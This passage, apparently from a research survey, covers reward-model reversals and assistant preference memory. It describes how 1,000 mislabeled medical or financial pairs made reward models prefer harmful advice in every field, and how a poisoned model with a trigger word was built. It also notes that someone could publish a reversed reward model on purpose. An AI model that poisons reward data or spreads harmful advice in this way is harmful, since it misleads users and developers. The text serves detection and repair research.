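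More data helped in only some tasks. When the number of comparisons rose from 780 to 52,326, success at feeding rose from 6% to 60%, but success at scratching rose only from 0% to 1.3%. Success at reaching rose from 4% to 10%, but the average true reward got worse. In a running task where the true reward depended almost entirely on forward speed, which was one of the inputs, about 7,000 comparisons were enough to learn a roughly correct reward.

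### Whether larger models reverse fewer pairs

Several pairs of reward models that differ mainly in size have been tested on RM-Bench. *DynaCF* reports the Qwen3 results, and Liu and colleagues report the others.

| Family | Parameters | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 4B → 8B | 91.3% → 90.3% | 41.3% → 49.8% |
| InternLM2 | 7B → 20B | 85.4% → 82.6% | 45.1% → 50.7% |
| Tulu 2.5, UltraFeedback data | 13B → 70B | 55.2% → 78.3% | 40.1% → 45.4% |
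| Tulu 2.5, mixed data | 13B → 70B | 69.7% → 72.8% | 46.2% → 50.7% |
| SteerLM | 13B → 70B | 73.8% → 48.3% | 34.8% → 54.3% |

The larger model did better on Hard pairs in every family, but none of these models scored above 55%. Even Nvidia's Nemotron, with 340 billion parameters, scored only 56.1%. The larger SteerLM model lost its preference for elaborate answers without getting better at recognising correct ones, so its average over Easy and Hard pairs fell from 54% to 51%. The two Qwen3 models were trained with different limits on text length, so the difference between their scores may not be due to size alone.

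Increasing model size therefore seems to reduce these reversals but not eliminate them. Among the four 13-billion-parameter models above, changing the dataset shifted Hard accuracy by 34 points, much more than changing the size did in any of these families.

A larger network can make a misleading reward harder to notice. In one comparison by Tien and colleagues, a larger network had the same effect as noisy labels. Its reward was closer to the true one than the smaller network's on the training behaviour (a distance of 0.210 against 0.233) but further from it after optimisation (0.707 against 0.598). Both networks were tiny by the standards of language models, so the result is a warning about how to test large reward models but only weak evidence of how they would perform.

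### Breaking the link between cue and quality

The feeding robot's training data lacked comparisons in which the spoon was behind the person's head. For language, the equivalent comparisons would be pairs in which a plain correct answer beats an elaborate wrong one. Researchers can also change how much existing pairs count in training, which is cheaper than collecting new ones.

DynaCF, the method of Liu, Miao and colleagues, looks for pairs that a reward model gets right because of surface cues. It uses counterfactuals, versions of the preferred answer with the same content but plainer wording or formatting, and compares each with the unchanged rejected answer. If the margin moves a lot or changes sign, the pair gets less weight:

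weight = max(0.1, 1 − s)

Here s is the average change in the margin plus a penalty for each change of sign. Suppose the margin is 1.2, and two plainer versions lower it to 1.0 and 0.8. The average change is 0.3, so the pair keeps a weight of 0.7. If the margin falls from 0.5 to −0.4, the weight drops to the minimum of 0.1.

Wang and colleagues use a method called patterning, which starts from the benchmark instead of a list of cues. They sample many slightly altered copies of a trained reward model. If the copies that do better on a training pair also tend to do better on Hard pairs, giving that pair more weight should improve Hard accuracy. They use these correlations to calculate a weight for every training pair, intended to lower accuracy on Easy pairs and raise it on Hard pairs, and then train again.

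| Reward model | Training | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Ordinary | 91.3% | 74.4% | 41.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | DynaCF | 91.1% | 78.2% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | Ordinary | 90.3% | 76.6% | 49.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | DynaCF | 90.4% | 78.0% | 54.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Ordinary | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Patterning | 73.6% | 69.1% | 56.6% |

With patterning, accuracy on Hard pairs rose by almost exactly as much as accuracy on Easy pairs fell. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) found the same kind of trade-off in the existing methods it tested. The trade-off can still be worthwhile, because some of the lost Easy accuracy came from the cue and not from recognising the better answer. Patterning directly targets RM-Bench results, so RewardBench 2 is a more independent check, and accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell by 1.4 points.

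DynaCF raised Hard accuracy with almost no loss of Easy accuracy, but it worked better when the researchers recalculated the weights throughout training. The 4B model's Hard accuracy was 50.0% with this method, but only 38.5% when they calculated the weights once, before training, because an untrained reward model hasn't yet learned which cues to rely on. The 50.0% is an average that includes safety prompts, on which reward models tend to do well, so accuracy in some other areas may still be below chance.

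The weights from patterning also worked on the 2B and 27B versions of Gemma 2 without recalculation, and partly worked on Llama 3.1 8B. This suggests that much of the problem lies in the training pairs rather than in any one network. Patterning had sharply reduced accuracy on safety prompts that a model should answer, and Wang and colleagues used the weights to trace most of the drop to a small class of training pairs. A version with separate targets for each subject scored 52.6% on Hard pairs and 82.0% on Easy ones, but lost 4.3 points on RewardBench 2.

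Weakening the link between cue and quality therefore reduces these reversals and can bring average accuracy on Hard pairs above chance, but it hasn't eliminated them. Neither method adds new pairs that contradict the cue, so these results don't show how much adding such pairs could reduce the reversals. Anyone using either method also needs some idea of what to look for, because DynaCF's rules cover only certain surface features and patterning corrects only what a benchmark measures.

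### Finding and repairing reversals in a finished model

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* studies reward models that rank a pair of answers correctly but reverse the order after a change that preserves the meaning. The researchers reworded answers or added remarks about the answers' quality. Among the HH-RLHF pairs that the Llama-based Skywork-Reward-V2 model had ranked correctly, rewording reversed 41% and added remarks reversed 36%. These figures are closer to worst-case rates than everyday ones, because the researchers kept trying changes until the order flipped or they reached a limit. In another reward model, deliberately trained on poisoned data, a single meaningless word in the prompt reversed 92.5% of such pairs.

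To detect these reversals, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents a model's internal activity as many features, only a few of which are active at a time. They trained a classifier to tell altered pairs from ordinary ones by how the features differed between the two answers. For rewording in the Skywork model, it was right 94.6% of the time, compared with 50.9% for a classifier using the raw internal activity. Accuracy fell to 72.5% when a different language model did the rewording, so part of the original result depended on the style of the model that did the original rewording.

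The researchers then tried to restore the right order without retraining the reward model. One method suppresses the 200 features whose activity rises most in altered text. The other uses all the features to learn a correction to each score, with a penalty for changing the scores of ordinary answers.

| Cause of the reversal | Order restored by suppressing features | Order restored by learned correction |
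|---|---|---|
| Rewording, Skywork model | 29.5% | 20.5% |
| Added remarks, Skywork model | 25.2% | 81.3% |
| Trigger word, poisoned model | 95.1% | 21.3% |

Neither method worked best for every cause, so a developer would need to know what kind of reversal to expect. Suppressing features to correct for rewording also made the Skywork model reverse 14% of the ordinary pairs it had ranked correctly, while the learned correction made it reverse 6%. The researchers think rewording is hardest to repair because it affects features that also carry legitimate meaning.

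## A reward model reversed by 1,000 examples from one field

Wrong labels in one field can reverse a reward model's judgement in others. Puri and Prakash (2026) showed this in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* with two models from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, one based on Llama-3.1-8B and the other on Qwen3-8B. *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports that an 8-billion-parameter model in the series ranked first among open reward models on seven benchmarks. Puri and Prakash retrained each model on 1,000 pairs of answers giving medical or financial advice, with the harmful answer in every pair marked as the better one. The models then also preferred harmful advice about law, sport and home repair.

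In language models, researchers call this kind of spread emergent misalignment. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 when they trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to write code with hidden security flaws. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) reports that such training can lead a model to suggest self-harm in reply to an everyday lifestyle question.

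One of the financial pairs concerns a 27-year-old who owes $11,000 on a credit card at 22% interest and has a new employer that matches retirement savings up to 6% of pay. The sound answer is to save enough to get the full match and put the rest towards the card. The harmful answer is to skip the match for a year or two, on the false grounds that a month's interest is more than a year's match. The interest is about $200 a month, and the match is worth several thousand dollars a year.

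A reward model might learn to recognise harmful answers by their style, so Puri and Prakash tried to remove such cues. A language model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, wrote the harmful and sound answers in separate passes so that it wouldn't write them as a contrasting pair. The people asking for advice state no plan or belief, so an answer can't score higher by agreeing with them. The instructions called for half of the harmful answers to urge a damaging action and half to discourage a necessary one, so that neither boldness nor caution would mark an answer as harmful. The harmful answers were 6% to 9% shorter on average, so a preference for longer answers can't explain the reversal.

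A different model, Claude Opus 4.8, wrote the 799 test pairs, about 100 in each of eight fields. If the reward models had only learned to recognise DeepSeek's way of writing bad advice, they should have done poorly on these pairs. But both sets came from similar instructions and contain the same kind of harm, plausible bad advice in a calm tone.

Puri and Prakash also trained a control version of each reward model on 1,000 medical pairs in which both answers were sound and the politer one was marked as better. If the controls had also come to prefer harm, the cause would have been narrow retraining in general rather than the harmful labels.

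### Preference for harm in eight fields

The table shows how often the Llama-based model scored the harmful answer higher.

| Field | Before retraining | Politeness control | Medical version | Financial version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Career | 0% | 9% | 86% | 98% |
| Financial | 0% | 3% | 83% | 100% |
| Home safety | 0% | 11% | 100% | 100% |
| Legal | 0% | 13% | 97% | 100% |
| Medical | 0% | 22% | 99% | 97% |
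| Relationships | 0% | 2% | 55% | 90% |
| Sports | 0% | 10% | 95% | 98% |
| Technology and security | 0% | 6% | 86% | 98% |
| All | 0% | 9.5% | 87.6% | 97.6% |

Elsewhere the paper gives 95.5% for the financial version, but 97.6% fits the detailed results better because it is the average across the eight fields. The difference doesn't affect the conclusion. The Qwen-based model gave similar results, at 91.5% for the medical version, 95.7% for the financial version and 7.3% for the control.

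The weakest result is for relationship advice after medical training. At 55%, the model can no longer tell sound relationship advice from harmful advice, but it hasn't clearly learned to prefer the harmful advice.

The control shows that most of the effect comes from the harmful labels, but it doesn't fully isolate their effect. The polite answers were 29% longer and contained more hedging words, and the harmful answers in the test also hedge more than the sound ones, so the control may have learned to score hedged answers higher. It also had less room for error, because its average margin in favour of sound answers fell from 37.1 to 3.0, while the standard deviation fell only from 13.3 to 2.3. If the margins followed a normal distribution, the harmful answer would score higher in about 9% of pairs.

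These figures come from LoRA, a method that saves compute by training small additions to a network and leaving its original weights unchanged. When Puri and Prakash retrained all the weights of the Llama-based model, the medical version preferred harm in 92.6% of pairs and the control in 19.4%. In the medical field, the control preferred harm in 40% of pairs, so even training for politeness can do considerable damage.

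### A benchmark that hardly moved

On RewardBench 2, the Llama-based model's score fell from 83.8% to 79.0% after financial training and to 78.5% after medical training. Both reversed versions still scored higher than the unmodified Qwen-based model, which scored 77.9%. A developer who chose by that score would pick a reversed model, which prefers harmful advice, even though the Qwen-based model made no mistakes on the same 799 pairs.

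*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) averages scores from six equally weighted parts. In five of them, the reward model has to pick the one right answer out of four, so guessing would score 25%. The six parts cover factual accuracy, precise instructions, maths, safety, staying on topic, and questions with several equally good answers. None compares sound advice with plausible harmful advice. The safety part tests whether a reward model correctly favours complying with a request or refusing it. Safety scores fell from 96.3% to 89.8% and 85.3%, whereas a model that had reversed its judgement of refusals would have scored close to 0%.

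Averaging also hides changes in individual parts. If the safety score had dropped to zero and the other five parts had stayed the same, the overall score would still have been about 68%.

The benchmark is still useful for its intended purpose. Malik and colleagues used 113 reward models to pick the best of 16 answers to questions in areas such as maths, coding and general knowledge. A reward model's benchmark score correlated at 0.87 with the quality of its picks. They caution that a high score is necessary but not sufficient for good training.

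### Where the reversal stops

The reversal is partial. Puri and Prakash also tested the models on 800 pairs of answers to eight open-ended questions that Betley's team had used. The Llama-based model still ranked most pairs correctly, preferring the harmful answer in 17% of them after medical training and 37% after financial training.

| Question | Medical version | Financial version |
|---|---|---|
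| Trouble with a husband | 69% | 90% |
| Making a quick buck | 21% | 68% |
| One wish | 34% | 55% |
| Feeling bored | 8% | 45% |
| Being ruler of the world | 1% | 18% |
| Philosophical thoughts | 2% | 13% |
| Thoughts on a given topic | 0% | 3% |
| Historical figures | 0% | 3% |

The rates are highest for the questions that most resemble requests for advice. One is about making a quick buck, and *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) points out that misaligned answers to it don't count as emergent in a model trained on financial advice. Without that question, the financial version's rate falls from 37% to 32%.

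The Qwen-based model went further, with rates of 24% and 51%. Even when the reversed models still ranked pairs correctly, they did so by much smaller margins. The Llama-based model's average margin in favour of the good answer fell from 31.8 to 1.7 after medical training and to 0.7 after financial training.

The models therefore seem to have learned something closer to "bad advice is better" than to "harm is better". Negating their scores would fix the ranking of the advice pairs, but it would also reverse the ranking of the refusals and most of the open-ended answers, which the models still rank correctly.

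### Two changes at the last token

A reward model reads the whole prompt and answer, but its score depends only on its internal vector h at the last token. The score is the inner product of h with a fixed vector w:

r = ‖w‖ · ‖h‖ · cos α

Here α is the angle between h and w. The score is positive if α is below 90° and negative if it is above. Retraining hardly changed w or the length of h, so the scores changed almost entirely because the angle did. The table gives the average angles in the Llama-based model and the scores calculated from them with the formula.

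| Version | Angle, sound answers | Angle, harmful answers | Score, sound | Score, harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 77.9° | 92.8° | 30.1 | −7.0 |
| Politeness control | 89.9° | 91.1° | 0.1 | −2.9 |
| Medical | 90.0° | 89.0° | 0.0 | 2.6 |
| Financial | 90.3° | 88.9° | −0.8 | 2.8 |

Puri and Prakash describe two changes. The first is compression, in which the vectors for sound and harmful answers move closer together. At the token position that determines the score, the angle between the two answers in a pair shrank from 27.6° to between 3.5° and 4.0° in all three retrained versions, including the control. When they averaged the vectors over all the tokens in an answer, the angle fell only from 28.8° to between 22° and 24°, so the models kept most of the distinction elsewhere.

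The second change is a small rotation that occurs only with harmful data. In the control, sound answers remained 1.2° closer to w than harmful ones. Harmful answers ended up closer by 1.0° in the medical version and 1.4° in the financial version.

Most of the compression happened before the reversal. After 10 of the 63 training steps, the difference between the two angles to w had shrunk by 70%, but the medical version preferred harm in only 8.1% of the test pairs and the financial version in 3.3%.

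This account describes the reversal more than it explains it. Because w and the length of h stay nearly constant, saying that harmful answers rotated closer to w amounts to saying that they score higher. The order of events in the harmful versions is also unsurprising, since a margin that moves gradually from −37 to +3 has to pass through small values first. It also makes sense that the margin stopped growing soon after it changed sign, because the medical version's average margin on medical pairs reached 5.4, where the training push is less than 0.5% of its maximum.

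The compression in the control is more interesting because nothing in the polite pairs required the model to change how it ranks sound and harmful advice. Puri and Prakash attribute it to narrow retraining in general, but part of the cause may be a reward-centring term in their training. This term usually penalises the square of the sum of the two scores in a pair, and its weight here is 0.01. If two sound answers each score about 30, the penalty is 0.01 × 60² = 36, far more than the ordinary loss on a pair with nearly equal scores, so training would quickly pull the scores of sound answers towards zero. A run without the term would show how much it contributes to the compression.

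It is also unknown whether compression is necessary for the reversal. Puri and Prakash suggest testing this with a penalty that stops the original margins from shrinking.

### Why one field was enough

A simple example shows why the training data doesn't confine the reversal to one field. Suppose a reward model initially scores an answer by its soundness, s, and let m be 1 for medical questions and 0 for all others. Retraining on reversed medical pairs could lead to either of two rules:

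- r = −s, which reverses every field
- r = s − 2ms, which reverses only medicine

Every training pair has m = 1, so both rules give the same scores and the same loss, and adding more medical pairs wouldn't distinguish between them. The first rule needs only a change of sign, while the second has to combine soundness with the field. The real models didn't follow either rule exactly, as the 55% for relationships shows, but they came much closer to the first.

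Studies of language models have also found that training favours the broad solution. Anna Soligo and colleagues showed in 2026 that a model can learn to be misaligned in only one field if a KL penalty restrains its behaviour in others. According to Puri and Prakash's summary of these results, the broad solution achieves a lower loss than the narrow one for the same size of change to the weights, and random disturbances affect it less. Kaczér and colleagues add that the narrow misalignment spreads to other fields after a little training without the penalty.

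Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for a narrow solution in another way. They trained an open language model on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules. No run learned the advice equally well while behaving meaningfully better on other questions. They tested only one model and one dataset, so the result doesn't rule out a narrow solution in other cases.

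The broad solution may be so easy to learn because the model already contains it. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, compared GPT-4o's internal features before and after training on bad advice. The feature that most strongly influenced misalignment responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and suppressing it made the retrained models behave better. On this account, the model learned many kinds of character from its original training text, and strengthening a malicious one makes bad advice more likely on every subject, not only medicine.

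The explanation may partly apply to reward models, even though they don't play characters. The Skywork models had already learned in their original training to recognise harmful advice in every field, so retraining only had to reverse how they scored it. If so, a more capable reward model would not be safer, because it would have a more general concept of harm for retraining to reverse.

Emergent misalignment isn't universal, though. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reproduced it in GPT-4o, but after training on insecure code, only 2 of 12 open language models showed it consistently. Both were very large, with 235 billion and 671 billion parameters. Models that were better aligned at the start deteriorated more. The training data also matters. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found more misalignment after training on bad advice than after training on insecure code.

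### Are reward models more vulnerable than language models?

Puri and Prakash also trained the underlying language models on the same pairs. One set of runs used direct preference optimization (DPO), and the other used supervised fine-tuning, which only trains the model to imitate the harmful answers.

| Starting model and training field | Reward model | Language model after DPO | Language model after imitation | Language model before |
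|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, medical | 87.6% | 66.8% | 54.2% | 24.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, financial | 97.6% | 71.2% | 56.1% | 24.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, medical | 91.5% | 30.0% | 46.3% | 22.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, financial | 95.7% | 30.9% | 47.4% | 22.5% |

They conclude that reward models are more vulnerable, but the columns measure different things. The reward model figures are how often the harmful answer got the higher score, while the language model figures are how often it had the higher average log probability per token. That probability depends partly on how natural the wording is, which may be why the harmful answer already had the higher one in almost a quarter of pairs before any retraining.

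The difference matters especially for DPO, because a DPO-trained model's implicit reward can be higher for the harmful answer even when the sound answer is still more probable overall. A fairer comparison would use that implicit reward.

This measure also doesn't predict what the language models write. On Betley's open-ended questions, the imitation-trained models gave misaligned answers between 1.2% and 8% of the time. The DPO-trained models gave none in 800 attempts, even though DPO had produced the stronger preference for harm in Llama.

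DPO, by contrast, widened the angle between sound and harmful answers in the Llama language model from 19° to more than 50° while shifting preferences towards harm. Reversing preferences therefore does not always require compression.

### From a reversed reward model to a harmful assistant

Developers often download open reward models and use them to train language models, so someone could publish a reversed one on purpose. A supplier who mislabels the examples from one field could also reverse a reward model by accident. Puri and Prakash didn't train a language model with a reversed reward model, and they describe this risk as inferred.

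Other experiments make this plausible. Wang and colleagues trained OpenAI's o3-mini with graders that rewarded inaccurate answers in four fields, and found significant misalignment outside many of those fields. Such a grader returns only a number, so the model had no harmful text to imitate. Magnus Jørgenvåg and colleagues found a similar result with open models in 2026. Puri and Prakash report that training with rewards produced stronger misalignment than training the model to imitate the same number of examples, and that even rewards that seemed harmless were enough to cause misalignment.

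Jørgenvåg's team first had to train the models briefly on examples. A well-behaved model rarely writes harmful advice, so a reversed reward has little to reinforce at the start. That may delay the damage, but it doesn't protect a model that already gives harmful advice occasionally.

The smaller scores of the reversed models would probably do little to limit the damage. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that training is slow when a reward model gives similar scores to the answers a language model is likely to write. But they also note that developers commonly rescale rewards before training, which would undo much of the shrinking. Even without rescaling, a margin of 2.6 is large enough that, with β = 0.5, ideal training would multiply the odds of the harmful answer against the sound one by about 180.

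### Catching the reversal

Testing on held-out pairs from the retraining data would not reveal the reversal, because their labels are backwards too. The medical version matched such labels on 99% of medical test pairs, so a developer who trusted the labels would think the reward model was excellent. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) argues more generally that a test from the training field shows only whether a model has learned that field's preferences, not whether its judgements hold in other fields.

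A developer could detect the reversal with a small set of advice pairs that have trustworthy labels. Before retraining, the Llama-based model preferred the harmful answer in none of 799 pairs. In a test with 20 pairs per field, the medical version would prefer the harmful answer in about 11 pairs on average even in relationships, its least affected field. Covering eight fields would take 160 pairs, few enough to run after every retraining. The results should be kept separate by field and type of question.

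The spread of the scores gives an earlier but less specific warning. On RewardBench 2, it shrank by a factor of three to six in every retrained Llama-based version, although accuracy changed little. A developer can measure this without labels by scoring the same answers before and after retraining. The spread also shrank in the politeness control, so a sudden drop doesn't prove a reversal, but it is a good reason to stop and test the model on the labelled pairs.

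Better data could prevent the spread to other fields. In the example with s and m, correctly labelled pairs from law or sport would rule out r = −s. Kaczér and colleagues tested a similar remedy in language models by mixing good answers from many fields into harmful training data. Good answers chosen at random helped only moderately and made the models less coherent. The researchers got the best results by removing refusals and choosing answers to which an aligned model assigned much higher probability than deliberately misaligned models did. A KL penalty also prevented broad misalignment, but it interfered with learning some harmless tasks.

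Adding good pairs from other fields would not correct the medical judgements, because the medical labels would still be wrong. Correcting them requires checking the medical labels, and a partial clean-up may not be enough. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4o became mildly misaligned when 25% of its health data was bad, although for code the figure was 75%. The malicious-character feature became noticeably more active at 5% bad data, before any misalignment appeared in their behavioural tests. Nobody has established the corresponding thresholds for reward models.

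Repair can be quick once someone has found the problem. Wang and colleagues trained a GPT-4o model that had learned from insecure code on 120 examples of secure code, which reduced its misalignment score to 0.1%. Training on correct health advice instead reduced it to 0.5%. But *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common interventions can hide emergent misalignment, so that it appears only in contexts that trigger it. Tests after such a repair should therefore include questions that closely resemble the original bad data.

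## Assistants that forget or reverse what a user told them

The reward models in the last section reversed because their new labels were wrong. A learner can also get a preference backwards from correct labels if it forgets the older ones.

In a constructed example, a learner estimates whether a user prefers short or long answers from 100 comparisons. The user chooses the short answer in 72 of the first 80. Developers pick the last 20 because the questions are unusual, and the user chooses the short answer in only 5 of them. A learner that keeps all 100 comparisons estimates that the user chooses short answers 77% of the time, while one that keeps only the last 20 estimates 25%. In log-odds, these estimates are +1.21 and −1.10, so the second learner gets the user's preference backwards with almost as much confidence as the first gets it right.

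The reversal requires both the short memory and the skewed selection of questions. If the last 20 questions had been ordinary ones, the user would have chosen the short answer about 18 times, and losing the other 80 comparisons would have done little harm. With a full memory, the 20 unusual comparisons are too few to outweigh the rest. But if developers keep adding unusual questions, a full memory only delays the error. Once there are 128 of them, the estimate falls to 50%, assuming the user still chooses the short answer to unusual questions at the same rate. A better remedy is to record how each question was chosen, so that developers can weight the comparisons to match what the user really asks. If unusual questions make up 5% of the user's real questions, the weighted estimate is 87%.

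If the user had changed their mind after the 80th comparison, 25% would be the right estimate and the full record would be misleading. The counts are the same in both cases, so the learner also needs information about why the recent comparisons differ.

Some reward models are designed to follow whatever comparisons appear in their input, including the one described in *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026). When the researchers reversed the example comparisons, the model agreed with them more often the more of them it was given, up to 89% of the time, even when they favoured harmful or dishonest answers. The researchers wanted this flexibility, but it means that whoever selects the examples also determines whether the model learns a preference or its reverse.

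### Ignoring a preference and believing its opposite

An assistant that forgets a user's preference goes back to its default for users it knows nothing about, while one that reverses the preference acts on its opposite. Suppose an assistant recommends jazz clubs to 70% of visitors to New Orleans who haven't mentioned music. If it forgets that a user dislikes jazz, it will recommend jazz clubs to that user 70% of the time. If it has instead recorded that the user likes jazz, it might do so 95% of the time. Only the reversal is worse than having no memory, so a test for reversal needs to compare the assistant's responses with and without the user's history.

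The New Orleans question comes from PrefEval, a benchmark introduced in *Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?* (Zhao, Hong and colleagues, 2025). PrefEval has 1,000 pairs, each made up of a user's preference and a later question. Each preference appears in three forms, one stated outright and two implied in dialogue. Up to 100,000 tokens of unrelated conversation separate the preference from the question. Zhao, Hong and colleagues chose questions for which an ordinary answer would probably violate the preference. An assistant that knows nothing about the user should therefore score close to zero, so a score that low is not evidence that an assistant has reversed the preference.

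The table shows how often four models followed restaurant preferences. The reminder is an instruction to consider the earlier discussion and respect the user's preference, without restating the preference.

| Model | 10 turns | 10 turns, with reminder | 300 turns | 300 turns, with reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7% | 45% | 2% | 2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7% | 91% | 9% | 5% |
| GPT-4o | 7% | 98% | 5% | 23% |
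| o1-preview | 50% | 98% | 14% | 98% |

Six other models, averaged over all 20 topics, scored between 10% and 17% after ten turns (about 3,000 tokens) without the reminder and between 46% and 99% with it. The reminder contains no information about the preference, so the models must still have had access to the preference but not used it. After 300 turns (about 103,000 tokens), the reminder helped three of the four models little or not at all, which looks more like a loss of the information.

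Zhao and colleagues used a language model to sort the errors into four types. In an unaware violation, the assistant gives a generic answer that conflicts with the preference. In an inconsistent violation, it acknowledges the preference correctly and then violates it. An unhelpful response recommends nothing relevant. In a "preference hallucination", the assistant attributes to the user a preference they never expressed and violates the real one.

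Without a special prompt, most of the models' errors were unaware violations, so the low scores mainly reflect a return to default behavior. Reminders and similar prompts reduced these errors but produced more hallucinated preferences, apparently because a model that can't find the preference sometimes invents one. A reversed preference would count as hallucinated, but so would any other invented preference, so the hallucination rate is only an upper limit on how often models reversed what a user had said.

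When a user stated one preference and later stated the opposite, the models followed the later one more often than when it was the only preference in the conversation.

These models date from 2024. In *Towards Natural Personalization*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on seven models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with histories of up to 247,000 tokens. Performance still dropped as conversations got longer and users expressed their preferences less directly. The paper also explains why multiple-choice tests overstate how well models remember dislikes. If a user dislikes something, all the wrong options contain it, so a model can pick the one option without it and not remember anything.

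### Preferences that change

When a user changes their mind, an assistant acting on an accurate memory of the old preference can behave as if it had learned the new one backwards. *Know Me, Respond to Me* (Jiang, Hao and colleagues, 2025) introduced PersonaMem to test this. It has more than 180 simulated user histories of 10, 20 or 60 sessions (about 32,000, 128,000 or one million tokens). The model picks one of four replies, and the wrong ones rely on outdated or irrelevant information about the user.

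At 128,000 tokens, the best of 15 models were right 52% of the time. On questions about the user's latest preference, the average was 43%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored only 9%, below the 25% expected from guessing. It may have been choosing the outdated preference, but the published scores don't show which wrong replies it picked. The models did better on questions about how a preference had changed over time, averaging 62%, so many of them could follow the change without applying the updated preference.

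A newer version of the benchmark, *PersonaMem-v2* (2025), puts more weight on preferences that users reveal indirectly. *HabitusMem* (Lu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses it to compare several kinds of memory in two recent open models, with 5,000 questions and histories of about 32,000 tokens.

| What the model receives | Qwen3.5-397B | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| No history | 44.6% | 26.6% |
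| Full history | 56.9% | 52.7% |
| A summary | 48.4% | 43.8% |
| Retrieved passages | 46.0% | 39.1% |
| Facts stored by Mem0, a memory system | 47.0% | 41.2% |
| HabitusMem's records | 53.7% | 48.4% |

Every memory system in the table scored between the no-history and full-history results, as it would if it had forgotten part of the history. These scores are averages, so they could still hide reversals in some areas. On knowledge questions, Qwen scored 64.4% with no history, 51.9% with the full history and 43.6% with retrieved passages, so information about the user lowered its score. Lu and colleagues think the history distracted it from questions it could otherwise answer. DeepSeek did better on the same questions when it had the history. Neither result shows that a model reversed what a user had said.

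*HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) measures how often models act on an outdated preference. One simulated user enjoys Socratic discussion until becoming a chief executive, then prefers direct advice but never says so. The benchmark's 4,245 questions cover 360 simulated users, each with six months of conversation averaging 163,000 tokens. Each question has five possible replies, and when a preference has changed, one of the wrong replies fits the old preference.

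The best of 25 models, Claude Opus 4.5, was right 52.8% of the time. Ten scored below the 20% expected from guessing, but this isn't evidence of reversal. Li and colleagues kept only questions that five models got wrong without the history, and some models scored below 20% even where the preference had never changed.

If models spread their errors evenly over the four wrong replies, the reply that follows the outdated preference would account for 25% of them. It accounted for 29.2% on average, and for more than 25% in all 25 models. If some errors come from sticking to the old preference and the rest are evenly spread, about 6% of the wrong answers come from sticking to the old preference. The effect is consistent across models but small.

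The outdated preference accounted for a larger share of errors, 37% to 47%, when five models saw only ten retrieved turns instead of the full history. By the same calculation, 16% to 29% of their errors came from sticking to that preference. Accuracy also fell. A search for the user's preferred discussion style tends to miss the conversation that mentions a promotion, because that conversation doesn't mention discussion styles. One common search method found the relevant conversation less often than a random draw would have.

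The newest models have the same difficulty. On 200 questions, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 28.5% with the full history and Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 63.5%. They did no better when given only the relevant conversations, scoring 27.0% and 58.0%. Adding one sentence in which the user states the change raised those scores by 22 and 11 points. Better memory would therefore not be enough, because the models also have to infer what a life event implies. People can often make this inference. In a check of 60 items, three annotators read the old preference and the conversation about the event, and a majority picked the intended new preference 87% of the time.

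The clearest evidence that models confidently return old values comes from simpler tests in which the user does state the change. In *When Context Changes*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) repeatedly assigned new values to a variable and asked for the current one. Of 333 wrong answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, 331 were old values of that variable. In preference dialogues, the researchers also trained a simple classifier to read the current preference from the model's internal activity. When the model answered with an old preference, the classifier still gave the current one an average probability of 85%. The model still had the update, but its attention gave more weight to the older statements. Redirecting that attention corrected most of these errors without retraining.

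Larger models return outdated values less often. With 256 old values in the prompt, GPT-4o returned one of them in 32 of 36 tests, while GPT-5 answered all 36 correctly. Current models still fail when the updates are complicated. On 40 questions about logs of 2,048 warehouse and software operations, GPT-5.6 Sol answered 9 correctly and Claude Opus 4.8 answered 18, though these logs contain no preferences.

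### How a stored dislike can come back as a like

In one of the paper's dialogues, a user says they learn best visually, later says they prefer reading, and then adds that "visual" was an earlier choice that is no longer current. Asked for the current preference, Qwen2.5-7B answered "visual". Mentioning "visual" again made that answer more likely, even though the user was saying it no longer applied. Repeating the old preference near the question led to the old answer in 75% to 95% of dialogues when the wording could be read as a renewed preference, and in about 26% when the user explicitly called it historical.

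A memory system can create a similar error when it shortens what it stores. If it condenses "I do not like jazz" to "Music: jazz", an assistant that reads the note will probably recommend jazz, and a better retriever will only find the wrong note more reliably. Repeated rewriting makes this error more likely. If each rewrite had a 1% chance of dropping the "not", the chance of losing it within 50 rewrites would be 39%. Later rewrites are unlikely to restore it unless the system has kept the user's own words.

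Retrieval by similarity carries a different risk. Such systems usually turn each text into a vector and look for stored vectors that point in nearly the same direction as the question's. In a constructed example, the three coordinates stand for jazz, olives and the user's attitude:

- "I like jazz" is (3, 0, 1)
- "I dislike jazz" is (3, 0, −1)
- "I dislike olives" is (0, 3, −1)

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way. It is 0.8 between the two statements about jazz and 0.1 between the two dislikes. A neutral question about jazz, at (3, 0, 0), is equally close to both jazz statements.

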